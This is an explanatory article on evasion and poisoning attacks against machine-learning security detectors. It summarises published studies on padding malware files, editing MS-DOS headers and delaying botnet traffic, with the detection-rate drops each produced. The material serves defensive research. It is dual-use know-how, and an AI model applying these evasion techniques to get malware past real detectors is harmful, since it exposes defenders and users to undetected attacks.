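# Why small changes defeat security classifiers, and why inserting malicious samples can sometimes help them

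## How a security classifier works and where it can be attacked

A security classifier, or detector, is a model that labels files, messages or network traffic as malicious or benign. A learning algorithm derives its decision rule from many labeled examples. Antivirus products, spam filters and network monitors use these models, usually alongside older techniques such as signatures, which match known threats.

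Unlike most other classifiers, security detectors face people who want them to fail, such as malware writers and spammers. These attackers can change a malicious input until the detector misses it, and in many experiments a slight change is enough. They can also insert their own samples into the data used to train the detector's next version. Well-chosen samples usually make detection worse, but badly chosen ones can leave it unchanged or even improve it. The effects of both attacks depend on how the detector classifies inputs.

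### From raw data to a verdict

Static malware detection judges a program file without running it. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released data on 1.1 million Windows program files and printed one file's record as an example. The record describes a 33,334-byte file that first appeared in January 2017. The file imports 41 functions from shared libraries, has no digital signature and contains 170 readable strings, with no web address among them.

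Some of these facts are names, such as those of the imported functions, and the model needs numbers. Anderson and Roth use feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots, so every file gets a list of the same length however many functions it imports. The complete list for a file has 2,351 numbers, which are its features. Researchers call the space of all such lists the feature space, and the real files, messages and traffic behind them the problem space. An attacker has to edit the real file and keep it working, while the verdict depends only on the features.

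This model consists of 100 small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether the file is longer than a certain number of bytes, and ends in a number. The model adds up the 100 numbers and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold set at 0.871, the detector flags any file that scores higher as malicious. A file that scored 0.90 would exceed the threshold by a margin of 0.029, which an attacker would have to remove to evade detection. The decision boundary, where the verdict switches, is the set of inputs whose score exactly equals the threshold.

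EMBER's successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), raised the number of features to 2,568 and the collection to 3.2 million files in six formats. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still relies on a classifier trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER.

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, follows the same steps with simpler arithmetic. Its features are the results of ready-made tests, each of which either fires or does not. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the scores of the tests that fire and declares the message spam if the sum reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. Egressif's *Spam filtering* gives a sample header from a flagged message. The tests that fired included one based on word statistics, which rated the message as almost certain spam, and one for messages that are mostly image.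 A valid cryptographic signature from the sending domain lowered the score. The total was 7.3, which is 2.3 above the threshold.

The scores are the learned part of this filter. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, they were generated by a perceptron, a very simple neural network, and produce about one false alarm per 2,500 legitimate messages. Because the total is a sum, anyone can work out how far it drops when a given test no longer matches. In a model built from decision trees, the effect of one change depends on the values of the other features.

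A network flow summarizes one exchange between two machines, recording how long it lasted and how many packets and bytes passed, but not what the bytes contained. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) studied detectors that inspect flows at the border router of a large enterprise for signs of botnets, which are groups of infected machines under remote control. One of their detectors is a random forest, a set of decision trees that each vote on the flow. Suppose a flow lasts 2 seconds and carries 240 bytes, and 70% of the trees vote "malicious". If the score is the share of "malicious" votes, 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5, the detector flags the flow with a margin of 0.2.

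### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

A detector can miss something malicious or flag something benign. A confusion matrix is a table of the four possible outcomes that shows these two errors separately. The numbers below follow an example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), with one malicious file for every hundred benign ones.

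| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign files | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also known as recall or true positive rate, is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags, here 99/100, or 99%. The false positive rate is the share of benign samples that it wrongly flags, here 100/10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 99/(99 + 100), or just under 50%. About half the alarms an analyst checks are therefore false, even though the first two rates look excellent. This happens because there are 100 benign files for every malicious one, so 1% of the benign files is as many as all the malware. Arp and colleagues call the failure to take this into account the base rate fallacy.

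Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal the problem. It is 99% in the table, and a detector that never flagged anything would score slightly higher. Accuracy can also stay high when detection gets much worse. When Arp and colleagues tested an Android malware detector on malicious apps from Google Play instead of Chinese stores, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, while its detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%.

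A detection rate also means little by itself. A detector that flags every file detects all malware, but it is useless because its false positive rate is also 100%. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers the detection rate. The EMBER model detects about 93% of malicious files with fewer than 0.1% false positives. Changing only the threshold raises detection to over 98%, with fewer than 1% false positives. On the 10,100 files in the table, the stricter threshold would give about 93 detections and at most 10 false alarms. The looser one would give about 98 detections and up to 100 false alarms, so detecting five more malicious files could mean 90 more false alarms.

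This is why a detection rate needs a false positive rate next to it, and why a comparison before and after an attack has to hold the false positive rate fixed. Otherwise a shift in the threshold can look like an effect of the attack. The rate to fix depends on the task. Joyce and colleagues report 94.48% detection at 1% false positives for their baseline model, but add that many malware tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. For spam, jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* recommends a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than misses, since most people mind a lost message far more than spam that gets through.

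Researchers must also choose the threshold using data other than the test set. If they tune it on the test files, they report a setting that they may be unable to find again on real traffic. Such mistakes are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten methodological pitfalls in each. More than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list of pitfalls to anyone designing an experiment.

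### Training, labels and retraining

Training a detector means choosing the numbers inside it, *w*, such as the scores of the spam tests or the values at the ends of the trees. The algorithm looks for the *w* that minimises a loss *L*(*D*, *w*), where *D* is the training data, a set of labelled samples. The loss penalises wrong scores on those samples and usually also penalises complicated models. Anderson and Roth trained on 300,000 malicious and 300,000 benign files and tested on 200,000 files from the last two months of 2017, all newer than the training files. Testing on files from the same months as the training files would have made the model look better than it was.

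Hardly anyone can inspect hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so the labels mostly come from other detectors. The usual source is VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with some 70 antivirus products. Anderson and Roth counted a file as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did, which they acknowledged makes the dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues required only five products to flag a file as malicious, as long as those products had no business ties to one another. They also had every apparently benign file rescanned at least 30 days after its first submission.

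The delay mattered because no product had at first flagged 6,315 of the malicious files in their collection, and labelling them immediately would have marked them all as benign. They left out files that were neither clearly malicious nor clearly benign. That is convenient for training, but Arp and colleagues warn that removing uncertain cases from test data biases the result.

Labels for mail and traffic come from other sources. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* invites users to contribute statistics from their own mail. The 20 million flows used by Apruzzese and colleagues come from a monitored network in which some machines were infected with malware from seven botnet families. The researchers set the ratio of legitimate to malicious flows at 85 to 15, a much larger share of attacks than the one in a hundred in the table above. A classifier tested on such data would have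 lower precision where attacks are rarer.

Malware changes over time, so a detector that isn't updated becomes less accurate. This is called concept drift. The models in *EMBER2024* still performed well on files from the twelve weeks after the training period, but did worse on 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. On those families, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is at best 1, was 0.90. Comparable models scored above 0.99 on the full test set. Part of that gap exists because malware made up less than 1% of the harder test and half of the full one, and rarer malware lowers precision by itself.

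Operators therefore retrain their detectors periodically on recent data. Each retraining brings in outside samples, some of which may come from an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that retraining to counter drift makes attacks easier.

### Evasion and poisoning, missed malware and false alarms

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that it crosses the decision boundary and an already trained detector misses it. The numbers *w* stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data *D*, so training produces a different *w* and moves the boundary for every later input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also sorts attacks by whether they happen at deployment or training, and distinguishes poisoners who control the labels of their samples from those who do not.

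Attackers also differ in the error they want to cause. An integrity attack tries to get malware past the detector, while an availability attack tries to make the detector useless, for example by causing a flood of false alarms. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that a successful integrity attack triggers no response, whereas a flood of false alarms will lead somebody to shut the system down and recalibrate it.

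| | Attack on integrity | Attack on availability |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (after training) | A changed malicious input passes as benign | Few examples |
| Poisoning (before training) | The retrained detector misses malware | The retrained detector floods its operators with false alarms |

In 2019, Apruzzese and colleagues knew of no availability attack on a deployed detector. NIST now lists one type, the energy-latency attack, but the examples it gives come from image and language models.

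Researchers differ on which poisoning attacks target availability and which target integrity. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) count any poisoning that aims to maximise a model's overall error as an availability attack, and reserve integrity for specific misclassifications. By that definition, inserting samples that make a detector miss malware of every kind is an availability attack. Apruzzese and colleagues would call it an integrity attack because the malware gets through. Their definition is more useful for detectors because missed malware lowers the detection rate, false alarms raise the false positive rate, and the two rates can be measured separately.

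### How much the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters *w*. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. In a gray-box attack, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or *w*. The attacker then usually collects similar data, trains a substitute model, prepares the attack against it and hopes the attack also works on the real detector. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of the four parts and can at most submit inputs and observe the verdicts.

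Biggio and Roli argue that even an attacker said to have no knowledge of a detector has some. The attacker knows what the detector is for, and so roughly what data it was trained on. The attacker must also have some idea of which changes to a program could affect the features the detector uses. For example, adding code that never runs can change the features of a static detector, but it doesn't affect a detector based on the program's behaviour.

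Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume that an attacker has full knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the combination of complete knowledge and complete control unrealistic in security, because an attacker with enough access to modify the detector would not need such attacks. This objection is stronger for control than for knowledge, since SpamAssassin publishes its scores and Anderson and Roth published their model, so anyone can study them. Arp and colleagues recommend white-box tests wherever possible, on the principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. White-box results are best read as a worst case, because a real attacker with less information may achieve less.

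### Early history

Research on such attacks began with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. A linear filter adds up word weights, much as SpamAssassin adds up test scores. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated computer worm signatures, and to 2008, against a spam filter. For a while nonlinear models looked safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the samples. Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack had been too weak for that kind of model. In the same year they evaded nonlinear detectors by following the gradient, the direction in feature space in which the score changes fastest. Šrndić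 and Laskov later used this method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. Szegedy and colleagues independently arrived at much the same technique while studying what image-recognition networks had learned. They had expected that only visible changes to a picture would alter its classification, but found that almost imperceptible changes were enough.

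## What counts as a small change to a program, message or network flow

In image recognition, a change is small if nobody can see it. Its size is easy to measure because pixel values all record brightness on the same scale. The features of a program or network flow have no common scale, since they mix seconds, bytes, port numbers and yes-or-no facts. Researchers therefore measure the size of a change in several ways, and the same change can be small by one measure and large by another. A change can also be small by these measures but impossible to make in a working program or real network flow.

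### Ways to measure size

Let *x* be the list of features that the detector reads and δ the list of changes to them, so that the detector reads *x* + δ after the attack. One measure of the size of δ, borrowed from image research, is the largest change to any single feature, written ‖δ‖∞. Researchers set a limit ε and allow every δ for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so all the features may change at once as long as none changes by more than ε.

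Researchers can apply a single limit, ε, to both seconds and bytes only if they first put them on a comparable scale. The value of ε is then hard to interpret until it is converted back into the original units. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did both for 42 features of network flows. Zaro took the logarithm of each feature and standardised the result, so a step of ε multiplies 1 + |*x*| by e^(εσ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. For the median feature, an ε of 0.05 means an increase of about 18%, 0.2 nearly doubles the value, and 0.5 multiplies it by five. Zaro considers limits up to 0.2 plausible for a real attacker and uses 0.5 only as a stress test.

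Another measure is the number of features that change, which suits detectors such as DREBIN, which examines Android apps. Each DREBIN feature is 1 if an app contains a particular component, such as a permission or a web address, and 0 if it doesn't. The largest change to any one feature is therefore 1, whether the attacker adds one component or a thousand. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues attacked a version of DREBIN with 10,000 features and counted how many features their changes added.

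For files, researchers can also calculate the share of bytes that changed, but this share depends heavily on file size. Appending 10,000 bytes makes the 33,334-byte program from the EMBER example 30% longer, but a 10-megabyte installer only 0.1% longer.

Difficulty for the attacker is the measure closest to what a defender wants to know. It includes the work of making the change, any loss of function and the risk of discovery while the attacker experiments. Pierazzi and colleagues needed a few minutes of computing time per app. An attacker who has to test variants on a live network has a harder task, because every attempt sends extra suspicious traffic. *NetDiffuser* (2026) expresses a form of this difficulty mathematically. It describes an attack that minimises the sum of two terms: the change multiplied by a weight *c*, and a penalty that stays high until the detector returns the result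 the attacker wants. Difficulty has no common unit, so it can rarely be compared between studies.

### Where the measures disagree

The table applies these measures to four changes. The numbers are illustrative, and each row assumes features that suit the type of input.

| Change | Largest change to a feature | Features changed | Bytes or words changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-second delay in a 0.1-second flow | Duration rises 51-fold | 3 of 20 | None | Low, unless the attack needs speed |
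| 100 bytes appended to a 10-megabyte program | About 0.001% of the file's length | Up to 257 | 0.001% added | Very low |
| Packing a program | Large | Many | Nearly all | Low |
| 5 ordinary words added to a 200-word spam message | 1 per word count | 5 | 2.5% added | Very low |

The delay comes from Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*. They added fixed amounts to botnet flows, from 1 to 120 seconds, 1 to 1,024 bytes and 1 to 100 packets, and changed up to four features at once. They aimed to produce flows "only marginally different" from the originals, but acknowledge choosing the exact values arbitrarily. Five seconds is one of their smaller steps. It lengthens a one-minute flow by 8%, but turns a 0.1-second flow into a 5.1-second one.

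Whether that exceeds a given ε depends on how durations are scaled, and both logarithmic and linear scaling are common. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, with durations in microseconds and a typical σ, a 51-fold increase would need an ε of about 1.2, more than twice the stress test's limit. On a linear scale that maps 0 to 120 seconds onto 0 to 1, the same delay would be a change of 0.04, which is within Zaro's lowest limit of 0.05.

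The delay also lowers the flow's byte and packet rates. If the flow carries 240 bytes, its bytes per second fall from 2,400 to 47, and its packets per second fall in proportion. A single delay therefore changes three features, the duration and both rates, without altering any bytes. A bot that reports to its controller now and then can easily wait five seconds, but a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server cannot.

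An attacker can easily append bytes to a Windows program without changing what it does, because the file can end with data that the operating system never loads into memory (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*). The added bytes can still change many of the features a detector uses. Suppose a detector reads the file's length and the share of the file that each of the 256 possible byte values makes up. Appending anything changes the length, so all 257 features may change, though none by much. Of the changes in the table whose size is known, this one affects the most features, even though the added bytes are a tiny share of the file.

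Packing is harder to classify as a small change. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts. The program behaves as before, but nearly every byte on disk is different, and a static detector can no longer read most of the imported functions and text strings. Packing tools are common, and makers of legitimate software use them too. Packing counts as a perturbation because it preserves the malicious function, but it is a large one when measured by bytes or features. If a packed file evades a detector, we learn that the detector depends on the file's outward form, but this is poor evidence that a small change would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues excluded obfuscation, a broader category that includes packing, from their attack because it can make an app look more suspicious.

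The change to the spam message is small by every measure in the table, although the number of changed features depends on the filter. In a filter that counts words, five features change. In SpamAssassin, the added words may affect only one feature, the test based on word statistics, but that test can contribute a large part of the score. Spam is also the most similar of the four cases to a picture, because a person has to read the message and act on it. The usual safeguards in research on text are therefore a limit on the number of edits and a survey of readers.

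### Why "imperceptible" is the wrong test

Programs and network flows have no human reader to notice a change. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) argues that imperceptibility is irrelevant to network data because human perception plays no part in it. Imperceptibility would also be a poor guide to whether an attack works. One wrong byte in a program's instructions can make it crash, while thousands of appended bytes can leave its behavior unchanged. Changing a port number from 80 to 81 is the smallest possible change, but it sends the connection to a different service.

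With pictures, a limit on δ does two jobs at once. It keeps a cat recognisable as a cat, and it keeps the picture from looking altered. For other inputs, researchers have to secure these things separately. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements:

- The attacker can make the change with the means available. For instance, it may be safe to add code to an app but not to remove any.
- The malicious function survives. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so researchers run tests on the original and the changed version.
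- The result looks plausible to an analyst who inspects it.
- The change withstands routine processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Appended bytes easily meet the second requirement but often fail the fourth, because a defender can remove redundant bytes before the detector reads the file. For Windows malware, Ling and colleagues require only that the changed file keep a valid format, run, and remain malicious.

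The values in a network flow must also be consistent with each other. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that a packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes. A flow of three packets therefore cannot carry more than 192 kilobytes, and an attacker who wants a larger total has to send more packets. Some flow collectors also cap the duration of a record, so a longer flow cannot appear in the data. A flow can't use both TCP and UDP, and some services run over only one of them.

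In their 2021 survey, Apruzzese and colleagues give a reason to care about the size of a change even if it meets all these conditions. An attacker could evade a detector by writing malware unlike anything in the training data, but that would test how well the detector handles new threats, not whether a slightly altered known threat gets through. Large changes can also set off other defences, such as a simple alarm for unusually long connections.

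### Feature space and problem space

These requirements apply to real files and traffic, but the mathematics of an attack usually deals with features. Let φ be the procedure that turns a program *z* into its features, so that φ(*z*) = *x*. An attack in feature space looks for a change δ such that *x* + δ scores below the threshold. The result is a list of numbers, and to use it the attacker needs a real program *z*′ for which φ(*z*′) = *x* + δ.

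Usually no formula can convert feature values back into a program. In EMBER, for example, many function names share each of the 1,024 slots, so an attacker can't tell from a slot's target value which function to add. Some lists of feature values match no program. Image attacks largely avoid this problem because the attacker can set each pixel directly.

Real edits also have side effects. To add one function call to an app, the attacker may have to add its parameters and the libraries it depends on, and these change further features. Pierazzi and colleagues write the modified app's features as φ(*z*′) = *x* + δ + η, where *x* is the original features, δ is the intended change, and η is the unintended changes, which can help or hurt the attacker. When the researchers copied pieces of code from benign apps into malware, they discarded any piece that made the app look more malicious overall.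 They also discarded any that added more than one new permission, since an app that requests too many looks suspicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted δ evades the detector in feature space. They also prove the converse for cases where the attacker can produce every permitted δ exactly with a valid edit. This condition is roughly true of pictures but generally false of software, so finding a δ that evades the detector for a program does not prove that a real attack exists. If no permitted δ evades the detector, real attacks are impossible, provided that the permitted set includes every change an attacker could actually make.

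Apruzzese and colleagues argue in their 2021 survey that attackers can lengthen a flow by making their malware pause, but can't directly edit the duration in the detector's records. That would require control of the component that converts traffic into features, which the researchers rank among the least realistic kinds of access. The survey lists 38 attack scenarios against network detectors, published up to March 2021, and only five changed the traffic itself.

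The other 33 still have some value. Adding five seconds to a recorded duration and recalculating the rates reasonably approximates a real pause, and many of the surveyed studies checked that their changed samples stayed valid and malicious. The objection applies fully to attacks that exist only as feature values. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) treats direct changes to features as fairly realistic for phishing pages, where the attacker controls the address and layout, but not for network flows, where some features are exact functions of others.

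Grini and colleagues tried to measure how common impossible examples are. They ran seven standard attack algorithms on NSL-KDD, a revised version of a 1999 network dataset, and filtered out examples that broke rules about protocols, services and connection flags. For the worst algorithm, 80.3% of the examples were invalid. Removing the invalid examples reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* also reports a large proportion of invalid examples.

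The 80.3% is a maximum from one old dataset, so it isn't an estimate for the whole field. A filter can also discard an example with a trivial error that an attacker could have corrected, or pass one whose protocol and service match but whose byte counts make no sense. Of the seven algorithms, Grini and colleagues consider one that changes only a few features the most practical. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* disputes the reasoning behind such judgements, because changing few features doesn't by itself make a record realistic. In the example of the five-second delay, the record is valid if the two rates change along with the duration, but impossible if only the duration changes.

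### How evaluations now enforce the constraints

Newer methods correct invalid examples instead of discarding them. In *CPAD* (Constraint-Projected Adversarial Attack), Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) first separate the features that an attacker may change from those that must stay fixed. Their method then repeatedly changes the features that most influence the verdict and moves the result back into the range and constraints of real traffic, a step known as projection. They tested it on password guessing, two kinds of denial-of-service attack and bot traffic, and report that the changed samples kept the characteristics of the attacks and still evaded a neural network.

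Zaro describes a similar correction. After each change, the procedure clips values to the range in the training data, rounds packet counts to whole numbers, and reorders the minimum, mean and maximum if they are out of order. Without rounding, an attack can easily produce an impossible flow. For example, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves malicious flows in a straight line towards the average benign flow. If a malicious flow has three packets and the average benign flow has six, a flow halfway between them would have 4.5.

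The choice of which features may change matters as much as the correction. Zaro lets the attacker alter what its own machine sends and when, which covers 42 of the 82 features, and holds the victim's replies fixed. That makes sense for an attack on somebody else's server, but in a botnet the attacker runs both the infected machine and the server that controls it, so Apruzzese and colleagues could reasonably change the incoming bytes too in their 2019 experiments. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) adds a middle category for features that an attacker can influence only indirectly, by repeating behaviour across many flows.

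Projection doesn't guarantee that any sequence of packets has the resulting features, so *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* calls its test a stress test in feature space. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) changed features without any protocol constraints. They likewise present their result as a weakness of the model and don't claim that every changed flow could occur. A limit on the size of a change can also exclude changes that are easy to make. The five-second delay on a very short flow would probably fall outside all of Zaro's limits, so a detector could pass a test that uses those limits and still miss traffic changed only by a pause.

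Editing the traffic and recomputing the features avoids both problems. In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations* (2026), Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues did this for Modbus TCP, a protocol that connects industrial controllers. They delayed packets or added meaningless bytes to them, within limits on packet length and the time between messages, then generated new flow records from the edited packets. Each record therefore comes from an actual sequence of packets and reflects the side effects of the edits. Detection still fell sharply in most of their tests. These two kinds of edit cover far fewer possibilities than a free search over features, so a detector that withstood both might still fail against a third kind.

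## How far detection rates fall under small changes

An evasion attack doesn't change the detector or its threshold, so the false positive rate stays the same and only the detection rate falls. Studies of network traffic usually report the detection rate before and after the attack, while studies of malware tend to report the evasion rate, which is the share of changed malicious files that the detector misses. To compare the two, we need to know what share of the files the detector caught before they were changed. An evasion rate of 60% means that detection fell from 100% to 40% if the detector originally caught every file, but only from 85% to 40% if it originally missed 15%.

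### Botnet traffic

In the 2019 botnet experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues, the attacker has infected one or more machines inside a large company and controls them from an outside server. The attacker knows that the company checks its traffic with a detector trained on similar malware, but has no access to the detector and can only change how the infected machines communicate.

The traffic comes from the public collection of 20 million flows described earlier, recorded on a network with dozens of machines. For each of the seven botnet families, Apruzzese and colleagues trained a separate detector on 80% of the family's malicious flows and tested it on the other 20%. They did this with three kinds of model: a random forest, a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network), and a nearest-neighbour model, which gives a flow the most common label among the training flows most similar to it.

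Small increases in the duration, bytes exchanged and number of packets of the malicious flows cut the detection rate of all three models to about a third of its original level. A detector that had caught 96 of every 100 botnet flows would now catch about 32. Unfamiliar malware can't explain this drop, because each detector was built for one malware family and tested only on that family.

Apruzzese and colleagues also tested random forests alone, in the 2019 experiment with fixed additions described earlier. They left out one botnet family that had only 63 malicious flows. The detectors used 20 features and caught 96.8% of the unchanged botnet flows on average, ranging from 86% for the hardest family to nearly 100% for the easiest. The researchers then changed four features (duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and packets), alone or together, in all 15 possible groups. Nine step sizes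 and six families brought the total to 810 sets of changed flows.

The second-largest step adds 60 seconds, 512 bytes and 50 packets to whichever of these features the attack changes, and the largest step doubles those amounts. At these two steps, the forests detected only about 15% of the flows, averaged over all the groups. A bot can often still work with such delays and extra data, but adding 50 packets to a flow that had three is a large change.

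The way a forest is trained also affects how far its detection rate falls. Apruzzese and colleagues trained a second group of forests in which a malicious flow's label was not the usual 1 but the share of trees in an earlier forest that had voted "malicious", such as 0.69. These detectors still caught about half the flows at the two largest steps, and a change in duration alone hardly affected them. They clearly outperformed the ordinary forests on 759 of the 810 sets. However, the earlier forest had been trained on all the malicious flows, including those in the test, so some information about the test flows may have leaked into the new labels.

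### Other tests on network traffic

Lengthening flows can by itself reduce detection rates substantially. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (2020) tested a detector for malware that contacts its controller over encrypted connections. When the attack could only increase flow duration, the detector missed 35.5% of the malicious flows, more than ten times as many as without the attack. It missed 58.8% when the attack could also shorten flows, which is beyond the attacker's means according to the paper. A cruder attack multiplied every duration by 100 and got 91.9% of the flows past the detector, but it pushed nearly all of them to the top of the detector's duration scale.

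Newer experiments have produced very different results. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) attacked detectors for networks of connected devices, such as cameras and sensors, without access to the detectors' internals. One detector used XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the last. Its detection rate for one kind of denial-of-service traffic fell from 100% to 14%. For traffic from backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access to a machine, every model's detection rate fell from over 90% to under 10%. The attack adds a minimal change in each round and needed one to ten rounds.

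In Zaro's tests, by contrast, XGBoost and a random forest withstood almost all the changes. Zaro also tested two neural networks, a small convolutional network and a transformer. The tests used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of simulated network attacks, with each detector's threshold set for 1% false positives. The table shows averages over five runs. As before, a limit ε of 0.2 lets the median feature almost double, and 0.5 lets it grow fivefold.

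| Change to the attack flows | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random, ε = 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Prepared on a substitute model, ε = 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| Guided by the detector's scores, ε = 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Guided by the detector's scores, ε = 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

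The score-guided attack changes one feature at a time and keeps every change that lowers the detector's score, so it could miss an evasion that requires several changes at once. Zaro therefore ran a solver that, for each flow, tries either to find a change within the limit that evades the trees or to prove that none exists. Even at ε = 0.5, the solver proved that at least 98.8% of the sampled flows could not evade the random forest and at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost.

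The neural networks did fairly well at a limit of 0.2 and much worse at 0.5. In the convolutional network's five runs, detection at 0.5 ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%. Its result at 0.2 was also somewhat inflated, because flows from the same attack session could appear in both the training and test data. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the convolutional network's detection rate at limits up to 0.2 fell to 80.3%, while both tree models stayed above 98%.

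Small changes defeated the random forests of Apruzzese and colleagues but not Zaro's, and it is hard to say why. The size of the changes explains part of the difference, since a five-second delay in a very short flow exceeds all of Zaro's limits. The mix of traffic explains little. Denial-of-service floods make up about two-thirds of Zaro's test flows, but the forest's detection rate is still 99.5% at limits up to 0.2 when every type of attack counts equally. The share of features the attackers could change also explains little, since it was 9 of 20 in the botnet experiment and 42 of 82 in Zaro's.

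Zaro suggests, but hasn't checked, that the trees rely on features the attacker can't control, such as the victim's replies. That protection would be weaker against a botnet, whose operator controls both ends of the connection. Whatever the reason, we can't tell whether a detector will withstand small changes just from knowing that it's a random forest.

### Malware files

Early research on malware files focused on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes instead of a prepared list of features. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt the network and trained and tested it on 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign programs. It detected an average of 84.7% of the malware across three splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points.

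The researchers then appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files. This was a white-box attack, so they could use the network's gradient to choose the bytes that would lower the score most. With 10,000 bytes added, 60% of the files evaded detection. Some of them might have evaded it unchanged, since the network missed about 15% of unmodified malware.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues describe the change as less than 1% of the bytes, but this is a share of the network's input, which holds a million bytes and is mostly zeros for a short file. They attacked only files of at most 990,000 bytes, which left room for the 10,000 bytes they added. The addition was therefore always more than 1% of the original file, and for a small program it could be a large share.

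Kolosnjaji and colleagues expected changes at the start of the file to work better than changes at the end, because the network reacted far more strongly to the first bytes. A year later, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) reported that changing a few bytes let most of the tested files evade MalConv. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) reports that this attack succeeded more than 86% of the time and changed only a header that Windows programs still carry for compatibility with MS-DOS. It also cites an attack that evaded MalConv 99% of the time by inserting up to 1,000 bytes into unused parts of the file.

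These are historical results against a single detector. Kozák and Jureček tested a wider range of attacks on MalConv and an EMBER-type decision-tree model, using existing research tools that modify malware automatically.

| Tool | Detector | What it changes | Files | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMG, choosing edits at random | Decision trees | Headers, sections, end of file | 6,595 | 36% |
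| MAB-Malware | Decision trees | Adds benign content, makes small edits | 6,614 | 75% |
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | The same | 5,397 | 91% |
| GAMMA | MalConv | Adds content from benign programs | 5,506 | 36% |
| FGSM | MalConv | Bytes in unused space or at the end | 5,090 | 42% |
| PartialDOS | MalConv | Part of the MS-DOS header | 3,065 | 93% |
| FullDOS | MalConv | The MS-DOS header and the short program after it | 2,035 | 56% |
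| ExtendDOS | MalConv | The same, plus the space up to the next header | 5,511 | 44% |

Surprisingly, the tools in the last three rows that can change more bytes do worse, probably because each rate refers to a different set of files. Kozák and Jureček discarded every file that a tool left unchanged, and a tool usually left a file unchanged because the detector had already missed it. The table therefore shows how widely evasion rates vary, but not which tool is best. Since discarding these files removed most of those the detector had already missed, an evasion rate of 36% means that detection fell from nearly 100% to about 64%.

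Kozák and Jureček also used the tools to make harmless programs look malicious. Depending on the tool, between 16% and 98% of the altered programs set off a false alarm. This is an attack on availability after training, a type of attack of which Apruzzese and colleagues knew no examples in 2019. An attacker would have to circulate altered copies of legitimate software to do any damage this way.

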